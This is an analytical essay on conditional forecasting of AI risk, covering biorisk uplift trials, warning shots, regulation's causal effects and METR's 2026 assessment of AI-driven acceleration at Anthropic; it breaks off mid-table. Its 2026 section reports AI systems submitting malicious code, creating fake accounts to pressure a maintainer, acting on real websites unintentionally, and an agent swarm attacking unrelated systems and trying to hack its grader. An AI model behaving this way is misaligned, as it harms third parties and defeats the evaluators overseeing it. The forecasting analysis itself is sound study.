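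The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues show the same pattern. Disagreement about which scenario would occur made up 0.3% of the total variance in their forecasts of US growth through 2030, while disagreement about growth within a scenario made up 16.1%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Cunningham had earlier concluded the opposite, that people disagree about the AI and not about the economics.

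Some of the apparent disagreement about consequences may really be about capabilities. In the pilot, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. Two people who picture different AI systems will expect different effects, and the survey records this as a disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their rapid scenario, but they think it is minor because most respondents who departed from the description did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. A more specific condition would help separate the two kinds of disagreement. The superforecasters' written reasons suggest that some disagreement would remain, however, because they expected technical and physical barriers, and human intervention, to prevent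 the extreme outcomes.

A forecaster who wants to reduce uncertainty about the second link therefore needs another kind of evidence, such as how quickly companies adopt a new system or whether safeguards hold up once many people try to get around them.

### When a condition arrives early

A forecaster may write a conditional forecast with one future in mind and then see the condition come true in a different one. This happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The study asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 top generalist forecasters, to estimate the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of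 troubleshooting experiments.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the study between 2030 and 2040. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the fivefold increase in risk prompted the researchers to find out how top virologists scored. They found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best team in April 2025, within months of the survey.

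The simplest response is to adopt the 1.5%, since the condition has come true. The experts had to suppose that AI achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026, and then give a forecast for 2028. The real result came about a year before the supposed one, so the dates are not a strong reason to discard the forecast.

What the experts imagined alongside the result is a bigger worry. Someone who thinks an ability is ten years away will probably picture the first model that has it as far better than today's models in other ways too. A model that passes the test early may lack those other abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert arrived at 1.5% by assuming a 60% chance that a model which passed would also give novices real help in a laboratory. The expert puts the annual risk at 2.3% with such help and 0.3% without it:

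0.6 × 2.3% + 0.4 × 0.3% = 1.5%

If the expert then learns that a model has passed but decides that it has only a 20% chance of giving that help, the risk is

0.2 × 2.3% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.7%

The original conditional forecast wasn't a mistake, because it averaged over the different ways a model might pass the test. The expert now knows more about which of them happened.

Early arrival can also raise the risk. If the model passed because AI in general was progressing faster than expected, its successors will be more capable by 2028 than the expert assumed, and governments will have had less time to prepare. Risk also depends on safeguards. In another of the study's scenarios, with AI giving non-experts much more help, the median risk was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A conditional forecast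 that didn't specify safeguards needs revising if they have since become stronger or weaker.

It would therefore have helped to ask each expert for the same conditional forecast at two dates, such as 2026 and 2031, and for a sentence on what else they assumed. If the risks at the two dates were similar, the forecast would need little adjustment for an early arrival. If they were very different, the forecaster would at least know which way to adjust. Without this information, it seems best to start from the written conditional and adjust it for specific, named differences, because a general claim that circumstances have changed would let the forecaster avoid any inconvenient update.

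### A trial of whether AI helps novices

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues at FRI, describes a later experiment that tested practical help more directly. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them access to either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from the summer of 2025. Before the results came out, FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how many people in each group would complete all three main tasks.

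| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models gave no detectable help, and the people who knew most about laboratories made the least accurate forecasts. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave a second forecast of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues count 26 who lowered their forecast, 30 who left it unchanged and nine who raised it, although they write that most revised slightly downwards. Forecasts of whether novices could complete a longer and harder procedure fell much more. An outbreak depends on many other things as well, so the result should be weaker evidence about an outbreak, just as evidence about rapid progress was weaker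 evidence about catastrophe.

The trial was also less decisive than the gap between 27% and 5.2% suggests. About four people with language models succeeded, compared with about five without them. If 27% had been right, about 21 people with the models would have succeeded, so the forecasters were clearly wrong about how well novices would do. But with so few successes, a rough 95% interval for the effect of the models runs from cutting the success rate by nearly four-fifths to almost tripling it. The median forecasts implied that the models would slightly more than double the rate, which falls within that interval, so a small downward revision looks about right.

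FRI began work on the first of these surveys in August 2025, after o3 had already met the condition in the earlier study, but the survey's median was 0.3%, the same as the earlier study's baseline, rather than 1.5%. The two panels contained different people, and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so this doesn't show that any individual failed to update. It does suggest that informed people in general had not concluded from the test result that the risk was five times higher.

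Forecasters in the follow-up survey also made new conditional forecasts. They imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, in which 25% of the novices with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. This fivefold uplift in laboratory success roughly doubled the median forecast of the risk of an outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, the median was 1.3%. Forecasters agreed more closely than in the first survey, but they had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the results.

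The forecasters didn't expect to need these conditionals soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with language models would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. But forecasters had also expected the virology result to take years, so the conditionals with higher success rates deserve more attention than those percentages suggest. A new trial would be a better reason to revise the outbreak forecast than another high score on a written test, because it would measure the practical help that forecasters had to imagine under the earlier conditional.

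## From an incident to forecasts of governance

Forecasters can learn what AI is capable of from a laboratory trial, but a serious incident also changes how people respond to AI. Suppose an AI system cuts off a city's electricity for a week. The blackout is a reason to raise a forecast of catastrophe because it shows that the danger is real, but it may also frighten a government into passing rules that prevent something worse, which is a reason to lower the forecast. Forecasters call an incident a *warning shot* if it is serious enough to show a danger but small enough to leave time to respond. A forecast of risk after a warning shot therefore has to include a forecast of the response.

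### A tree with a response on it

Suppose a forecaster currently puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. After a certain kind of incident, the forecaster would put it at 8% if nobody responded effectively and at 2% if somebody did. If r is the chance of an effective response, the risk just after the incident is

r × 2% + (1 − r) × 8%

| Chance of an effective response | Risk after the incident | Change from 5% |
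|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4% | +2.4 points |
| 30% | 6.2% | +1.2 points |
| 50% | 5.0% | none |
| 70% | 3.8% | −1.2 points |
| 90% | 2.6% | −2.4 points |

Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous the incident shows AI to be and still update in opposite directions. The break-even probability of a response is 50%, which is the rise in risk without a response (8 − 5) divided by the amount a response reduces risk (8 − 2).

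The two forecasters must also react in opposite ways if the incident never happens. Suppose both give the incident a 20% chance. By the law of total probability, its absence lowers the risk to 4.7% for the forecaster who gives an effective response a 30% chance, and raises it to 5.3% for the one who gives that response a 70% chance. This increase makes sense if AI keeps getting more capable and nothing prompts anyone to prepare. The most dangerous systems may also be the best at avoiding visible misbehaviour.

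A forecaster should update twice, first on the incident and then on the response to it. One who moved from 5% to 6.2% after the incident should later fall to 2% if effective rules arrive, or rise to 8% once it is clear that they won't. Some responses could also increase the risk, for example if a government decides that it must build a more powerful system before its rivals do. If there is a 30% chance of an effective response, a 50% chance of none, and a 20% chance of a response that raises the risk to 14%, the forecast after the incident should be 7.4% instead of 6.2%.

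### What experts expect after a warning shot

In the conditional trees study, five experts considered an "administrative disempowerment warning shot", McCaslin and colleagues' term for AI locking many people out of things like their money, voting or travel by 2030. On average, the five gave this a 37% chance and thought it would multiply the risk of extinction by 1.9. That would raise the whole expert group's average forecast of extinction from 17% to about 32%.

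*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the full report on FRI's adversarial collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters, and it has a more complicated result. The 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" participants forecast the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 if various events happened by 2030. One of these was "escalating warning shots", meaning two separate events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. Participants forecast the risk given this event twice, spending about ten minutes on one forecast and about an hour on the other. The table gives each group's median risk.

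| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptical, if it happens | Sceptical, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot (ten minutes) | 32% | 22% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (ten minutes) | 37% | 23% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots (one hour) | 17% | 23% | 1.3% | 0.10% |

The concerned participants forecast *lower* risk after escalating warning shots, which the Forecasting Research Institute attributed mostly to an expectation that such disasters would spur leaders and the public into action. The Institute contrasted this with the experts' answer about the lockout. It suggested that experts may not expect a lockout to provoke a useful reaction, or may think it especially hard to recover from. The few experts who happened to get that question may also have had less faith in society's response.

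That explanation is plausible, but it relies on the one-hour forecasts. In its ten-minute forecasts, the same group had expected escalating warning shots to raise the risk by 14 percentage points. Perhaps forecasters think of the danger at once and of the response only after some thought, in which case the slower forecast is better. But these are medians of 11 people, and the question's wording may have changed slightly between the two rounds, as another question's did, so the evidence does not establish that worried experts find warning shots reassuring.

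The sceptics became more worried in every version, and after an hour's thought they put the risk 13 times higher with escalating warning shots than without. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics tended to argue that AI was unlikely to do much harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of trouble. Two disasters, the second deadlier than the first, would be evidence against both beliefs. Someone who already expected disasters but doubted that anyone would respond might think the same events would finally force governments to act.

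Question writers can remove much of this ambiguity by including the response in the event's definition. McCaslin and colleagues did so in their question about AI killing over a million people, which also requires a panel of experts to find that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger. Everyone who answered was therefore assuming an ineffective response. Asking each forecaster two questions, one with an effective response and one without, would also show how much they think the response matters.

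### Conditional and causal questions

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about protective measures. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 9% if governments enforced an international pause in AI research of at least six months by 2030, and 22% if they didn't. The 13-point difference may reflect more than the effect of the pause itself, because governments that manage to agree on a pause and enforce it are probably better at cooperating in general, which would reduce the risk in other ways too.

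The error can also make a precaution look harmful. The same group put the risk at 30% if developers tried to disable a power-seeking AI by 2030, and at 18% if they didn't. The first forecast is higher because an attempt would show that a power-seeking AI exists, and few people would argue that leaving it running is safer.

The survey's wording allowed two readings. Participants could estimate the event's effect with everything else held equal, or they could also take into account everything they would learn about the world from the event. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants did the latter, and so warn that the answers can't show whether an event would be good or bad in itself. They give the example of regulation, which might reduce risk but might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to need it.

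A hypothetical example shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose clear signs of danger appear in 30% of futures, and governments regulate strictly in 70% of those futures and 10% of the others.

| Signs of danger | Strict regulation | Share of futures | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 21% | 12% |
| Yes | No | 9% | 20% |
| No | Yes | 7% | 1% |
| No | No | 63% | 2% |

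Regulation lowers the risk whether or not there are signs of danger. Yet the conditional forecasts are

with regulation: (0.21 × 12% + 0.07 × 1%) / 0.28 = 9.3%

without regulation: (0.09 × 20% + 0.63 × 2%) / 0.72 = 4.3%

The risk is more than twice as high in the futures with regulation, because three-quarters of them are dangerous ones. To find the effect of regulation, we have to keep the mix of futures the same and change only the rules:

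if governments always regulate: 0.30 × 12% + 0.70 × 1% = 4.3%

if they never do: 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 2% = 7.4%

Statisticians write the probability of U under regulation as P(U|do(regulation)), where "do" means someone imposes the rules regardless of the circumstances. A legislator who relied on the ordinary conditional probabilities would vote against a law that reduces the risk by about three percentage points.

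Someone choosing a policy should therefore ask forecasters how the law itself would change the risk. For example, forecasters could imagine that a bill comes to a vote on a stated date, that the legislature is evenly split, and that the result depends on whether one member misses a train. They would then estimate the risk if the bill passes and the risk if it fails. The world is the same in both cases up to the vote, so any difference in risk must come from the law. The question should also state what everyone knows about the danger by then. If the signs are already clear, the relevant comparison in the example is 12% against 20%.

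The ordinary conditional is still right for someone who only reads the news, but the direction of the update depends on what they already knew. In the example, someone who hasn't heard about signs of danger starts at 5.7%, and news of strict regulation raises their forecast to 9.3%. Someone who has already seen the signs starts at 14.4%, and the same news lowers their forecast to 12%. When a government restricts an AI system without publishing its reasons, as the US did in June 2026, outsiders are closer to the first person's position and officials to the second's.

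### How surprising would an incident be?

LEAP asked for the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives rough overall chances of 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

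An event this likely can't raise a forecast of catastrophe much. The probability of catastrophe given the event, P(U|E), can't exceed P(U)/P(E), so an expert who gives the event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 can multiply the risk by at most 1/0.62, or about 1.6, on learning that it will. From 5%, the highest possible forecast is about 8%. The event is much less likely to happen by 2031, so the limit for that date is more than six times the current risk. Forecasters may therefore have good reason to react more strongly to a first disaster in 2028 than to the same disaster in 2045.

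The effect on governance also depends on the type of incident. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. A faulty control program that kills 60 people would meet the criteria without showing that AI systems seek power or deceive their makers. Such an incident might lead to better testing of power station software but do little about the dangers that worry the most pessimistic experts. A tree should therefore have separate branches for at least those kinds of incident that would call for different rules.

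### The argument that warning shots change little

Some people doubt that even a shocking incident would lead to effective protection. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much. He mainly compared them to COVID-19, which killed millions of people and drew attention to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, yet governments didn't ban that research. The US did order a halt to federal funding for dangerous work of this kind, but only in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

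A simple calculation supports the same conclusion. For an incident to lead to effective protection, people must recognise it as a sign of a wider danger, somebody must have a workable proposal, a government must adopt it, and the rules must work. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 60%, 40% and 50%, each given that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of an effective response is about 10%. With that 10% in the tree above, the incident would raise the risk from 5% to 7.4%.

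One weakness of this calculation is that people tend to judge each step separately. A government frightened enough to adopt a strict law is also more likely than usual to enforce it, so the later probabilities should often be higher than they first appear. There may also be more than one incident. If three independent incidents each have a 10% chance of producing an effective response, there is a 27% chance that at least one does. An event also needn't hurt anyone to change policy or opinion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts during the adversarial collaboration said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

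Political scientists have studied for decades how disasters affect policy. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland examined *focusing events*, which are sudden and fairly rare, do harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that attention alone was seldom enough to change policy. Much depended on whether an organised group was ready to use the event. Scientists and engineers who worked on earthquakes pressed for research and better building standards, but no comparable group lobbied on hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief.

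The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is the classic example of a disaster that led to legislation. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law. The tanker ran aground in March 1989, and the president signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The spill broke a deadlock over existing proposals rather than prompting legislators to think of a solution. Forecasters shouldn't estimate the chance of a response from such cases alone, because people remember the disasters that changed the law better than the many that didn't.

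This research suggests checking, before estimating r for an AI incident, whether a draft law or detailed plan already exists, who would campaign for and against it, and whether the public would hear about the incident at all. An AI system's misbehaviour inside a company may come out months later in a technical report, which gives it much less political force than an oil-covered beach.

### Responses in 2026

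The events of 2026 are a first test, though none was a disaster on the scale of LEAP's harm event. In June, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But within weeks, the government had issued its directive against Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. Governments can therefore act on a perceived danger before anyone dies and without passing a law, so a forecaster who watched only for legislation would have missed these actions.

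In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute, which says no harm resulted, replayed the scenario and published its findings in October. Anthropic called the behaviour a severe form of dishonesty. That month it also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during its own evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was a quick, practical response to a specific fault, but it didn't bind anyone else.

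The most discussed incident involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

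In an essay published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, but that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had objected to the idea two days earlier and neither the US nor the Chinese government had taken it up. By late November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a White House accord had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry, and that the US had moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

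The Hugging Face incident does not explain all of this. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, and the first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement cites the same acceleration and does not mention any incident. As with the *Exxon Valdez*, the proposals already had supporters before the incident.

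A forecaster can allow for this by estimating what would have happened anyway. Suppose that, without the incident, there was a 60% chance that a leading company would call for a slowdown by the end of the year, and that the incident raised this to 90%. Then the incident accounts for only a third of the 90%. The events of autumn 2026 should raise estimates of how readily AI companies respond to danger, but they are weaker evidence of how much difference any particular incident makes.

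### What a six-week delay achieves

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay.

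The day after the announcement, the AI Futures Project estimated the effects of this and other measures. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay affects one training run, while Anthropic's other research continues.

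This is a good example of how to forecast the causal effect of a response. The forecasters named a specific measure and outcome, then compared a world with the measure to an otherwise identical world without it. An ordinary conditional forecast, which doesn't hold everything else fixed, might well move in the opposite direction, since a company that delays its own product may know something worrying.

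Lifland also assessed a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model for research into making AI more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. To turn such delays into changes in risk, a forecaster also needs to estimate how much extra time helps. The last column of the table assumes, purely for illustration, that a year's delay would lower the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4% and that shorter delays would help in proportion.

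| Measure | Median delay in the model | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | 0.01 points |
| 14-day waiting period throughout AI's takeoff | About 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 0.08 points |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months to the same milestone | 0.3–0.4 points |

A short wait has a larger effect than a longer one-off delay because it applies again to each new model. But Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their figures are broadly in line with Lifland's, but they come from the same forecasting model, so they don't independently support his. Lifland stresses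 that the estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the 60–90-day wait generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

People who agree on the length of a delay may still disagree on whether it is enough. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not delay progress that long. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an agreement with China. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate even on the optimistic assumption that superhuman AI is still six generations of models away, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

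Developers may also find ways around a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree not to train models beyond a certain *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this limit would help, but less than other measures, partly because companies could game it. Pachocki acknowledges that it would not cover progress made after pretraining. A forecast of a rule's effect should include the chance that progress continues in ways the rule does not limit.

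The two-to-three-day estimate also leaves out part of what Anthropic hoped to gain. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, that could matter more than any benefit from the delay itself. Other companies might follow Anthropic's example, or they might use the time to catch up. A full forecast would estimate each of these effects separately.

All of this affects the chance of an *effective* response in the original tree. Suppose a forecaster thinks an incident has an 80% chance of provoking some response, but expects only a third of such responses to reduce the risk as much as the 2% branch requires. The chance of an effective response is then about 27%, and the incident raises the forecast of catastrophe from 5% to 6.4%. Someone who counted every response as effective would get 3.2% and wrongly conclude that the incident had made a catastrophe less likely.

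## When the forecast had nearly ruled the event out

The updates so far assumed the forecaster's tree was right and used it to work out what the news meant. That assumption is harder to justify when the tree gave the event only a few per cent chance. An event given a 4% chance may have been much more likely than that if the forecaster's model is wrong, so its occurrence is evidence about the model as well as about the world.

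### Leaving room for a wrong model

To use that evidence, a forecaster needs a *catch-all*, which is the probability reserved for explanations or futures that they haven't spelled out. Suppose a forecaster has 90% confidence in a model and puts the other 10% in a catch-all. Under the model, the event has a 4% chance. If the model is wrong in some unknown way, the forecaster guesses 30%. The overall chance is

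0.90 × 4% + 0.10 × 30% = 3.6% + 3.0% = 6.6%

If the event happens, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall to 3.6/6.6, or about 55%, with the other 45% going to the catch-all. A forecaster who was nearly sure of the model should now be close to undecided, even though the model gave the event some chance.

The event also raises the forecast of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 4% if the model is right and 14% if it is wrong, which averages to the 5% in the running example. With the new weights, the risk is 0.55 × 4% + 0.45 × 14%, or 8.5%. This assumes the event changes neither risk. On the same assumption, a forecaster without a catch-all would forecast 4% both before and after the event.

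A second, unrelated surprise of the same size would cut confidence in the model from 55% to 14%. If the first event had not happened, confidence would have risen from 90% to 92.5%.

The 30% matters a great deal, but it is the least well-supported number here, because nobody can calculate what follows from explanations that haven't been written down.

| Chance of the event if the model is wrong | Confidence in the model afterwards |
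|---|---|
| 4% | 90% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 30% | 55% |
| 60% | 38% |

Past forecasts offer a rough check. If events that had a 4% chance under similar models actually happened 10% of the time, then 6.6% is too low, and the forecaster should raise either the 30% or the catch-all's share. Past errors can also suggest which way a model is likely to be wrong. Recent forecasts of AI progress mostly underestimated its speed, and Todd found that even the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. A catch-all for AI progress should therefore give plenty of weight to progress faster than the model allows.

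### Keeping the tree, extending it or redrawing it

The economics paper *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) describes someone who considers several models possible and works with the one that seems most likely. If news arrives that had more than some threshold probability under that model, say 5%, this person applies Bayes' rule within it. If the news was less likely than that, they use Bayes' rule to reweigh all the models, pick whichever is now the most likely, and update within it.

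In the example above, the 4% event would trigger this review, but the person would keep the old model because, at 55%, it is still more probable than the catch-all. After a second surprise they would drop it, and their estimate of the risk would jump from 4% to 14%. Someone who averages over the model and the catch-all would instead raise their estimate from 5% to 8.5% after the first surprise and to 12.6% after the second.

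Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) consider a different problem, in which a person recognises a possibility they had not thought of. Under their answer, *reverse Bayesianism*, the person reduces the probabilities of the old possibilities in equal proportion to make room for the new one, so the ratios between the old ones don't change. Suppose a forecaster's tree has three branches for what happens when a dangerous AI model appears: its developer withholds it (50%), a government blocks its release (30%) or nobody acts (20%). The US directive of June 2026 then makes the forecaster realise that a government could restrict a model already on sale. If the forecaster gives this new branch 20%, the others fall to 40%, 24% and 16%.

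The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new branch should get, and it applies only to recognizing the new possibility. If the event that revealed this possibility is also evidence about the old branches, their ratios must change by Bayes' rule. If the tree already had a catch-all, the new branch's probability should come from there first, since the catch-all was meant to cover futures like this one.

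The usual objection to Ortoleva's account is that any threshold is arbitrary. With a threshold of 5%, someone who gave an event 4.9% reconsiders everything, while someone who gave it 5.1% carries on as before. The result can also depend on whether events are reported together. If two independent events each had a 20% chance, learning of them on different days never triggers a rethink, but learning of both at once does, because their joint probability is 4%. Averaging over a catch-all avoids these problems because confidence in the model falls smoothly. A threshold is still useful for deciding when to review the model. A forecaster can't do that after every piece of news, and a rule such as "review the model whenever something I gave less than 5% happens" at least prevents them from deciding case by case which surprises to ignore.

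After a surprising event, it helps forecasters to ask what they would have had to believe beforehand for it to be unsurprising. If a different probability on an existing branch would have been enough, they can keep the tree and change that probability. The Navier–Stokes proof mostly called for this kind of update, because LEAP's scenarios already included rapid progress. If no branch describes the event but the existing branches still make sense, forecasters can add one. If the event contradicts an assumption that most of the branches share, they need to redraw the tree.

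Besides taking work, redrawing discards conditional forecasts that the forecaster made before the news and so could not have adjusted to fit it. It therefore seems sensible to try the smaller repairs first, and to redraw when they would require several improbable numbers at once or when the catch-all has more probability than the model.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026 a group of forecasters had to make this choice in public. The event was METR's publication of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR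 concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The estimates vary with the data and the method:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
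| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

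METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the result, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR says much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

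### The forecasts that the report surprised

Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had published new forecasts for several AI milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is roughly the equivalent for research, where the company would rather rely only on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

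*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took METR's figures to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it speeds progress up by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, when the causes multiply and 1.8 when they add.) The group's forecasts come from a computer model, and each forecaster supplies their own inputs. Even with the inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. That is at least 4.6 bits of surprise, about as much as the Navier–Stokes proof was to LEAP's median expert.

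The group had already revised its forecasts twice that year. The table shows each forecaster's median date for an automated coder.

| | Start of 2026 | April | August | 10th to 90th percentile in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

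The April revision changed the numbers but kept the same tree. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their assumed doubling time for the length of coding tasks AI could manage from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because new models were improving faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task an automated coder would need to manage from three years of a person's work to one. They mentioned that some researchers at AI companies expected automated research even sooner, but gave this little weight.

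In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extended the group's model with two more ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive, one based on companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version of the second uses Kokotajlo's median estimates that AI made programmers twice as fast, that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup, and that the *extra* speed (the speedup factor minus one) doubled every five months. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

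The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, and they said this made them more confident. Three months later, METR's report contradicted the model. The methods were less independent than they looked, since Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs to all three of his. For example, Anthropic's staff had said in an April survey that AI made them about four times as fast, but he settled on twice as fast, partly because employees probably overestimate the effect.

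The forecasters allowed for errors in the model, but mostly by shifting their forecasts toward slower progress. Lifland moved his dates later to account for unnoticed mistakes and limitations. Halstead thought a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Both adjustments are reasonable if the danger is that the model has left out an obstacle. But an unknown factor can also speed up progress, and the surprise in November was of that kind.

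### Filtering the simulated futures

The AI Futures Project first used its existing model, which simulates many possible futures with different values for inputs such as how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments. For each future, the model calculates the speed-up from AI at every date and the date on which a superhuman AI researcher arrives. The forecasters kept only the futures that matched the speed-up observed in November and looked at when the superhuman researcher arrived in them.

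This is Bayes' rule carried out by counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 simulated futures:

| Underlying progress | Simulated futures | Share that match in November | Futures kept | Probability afterwards |
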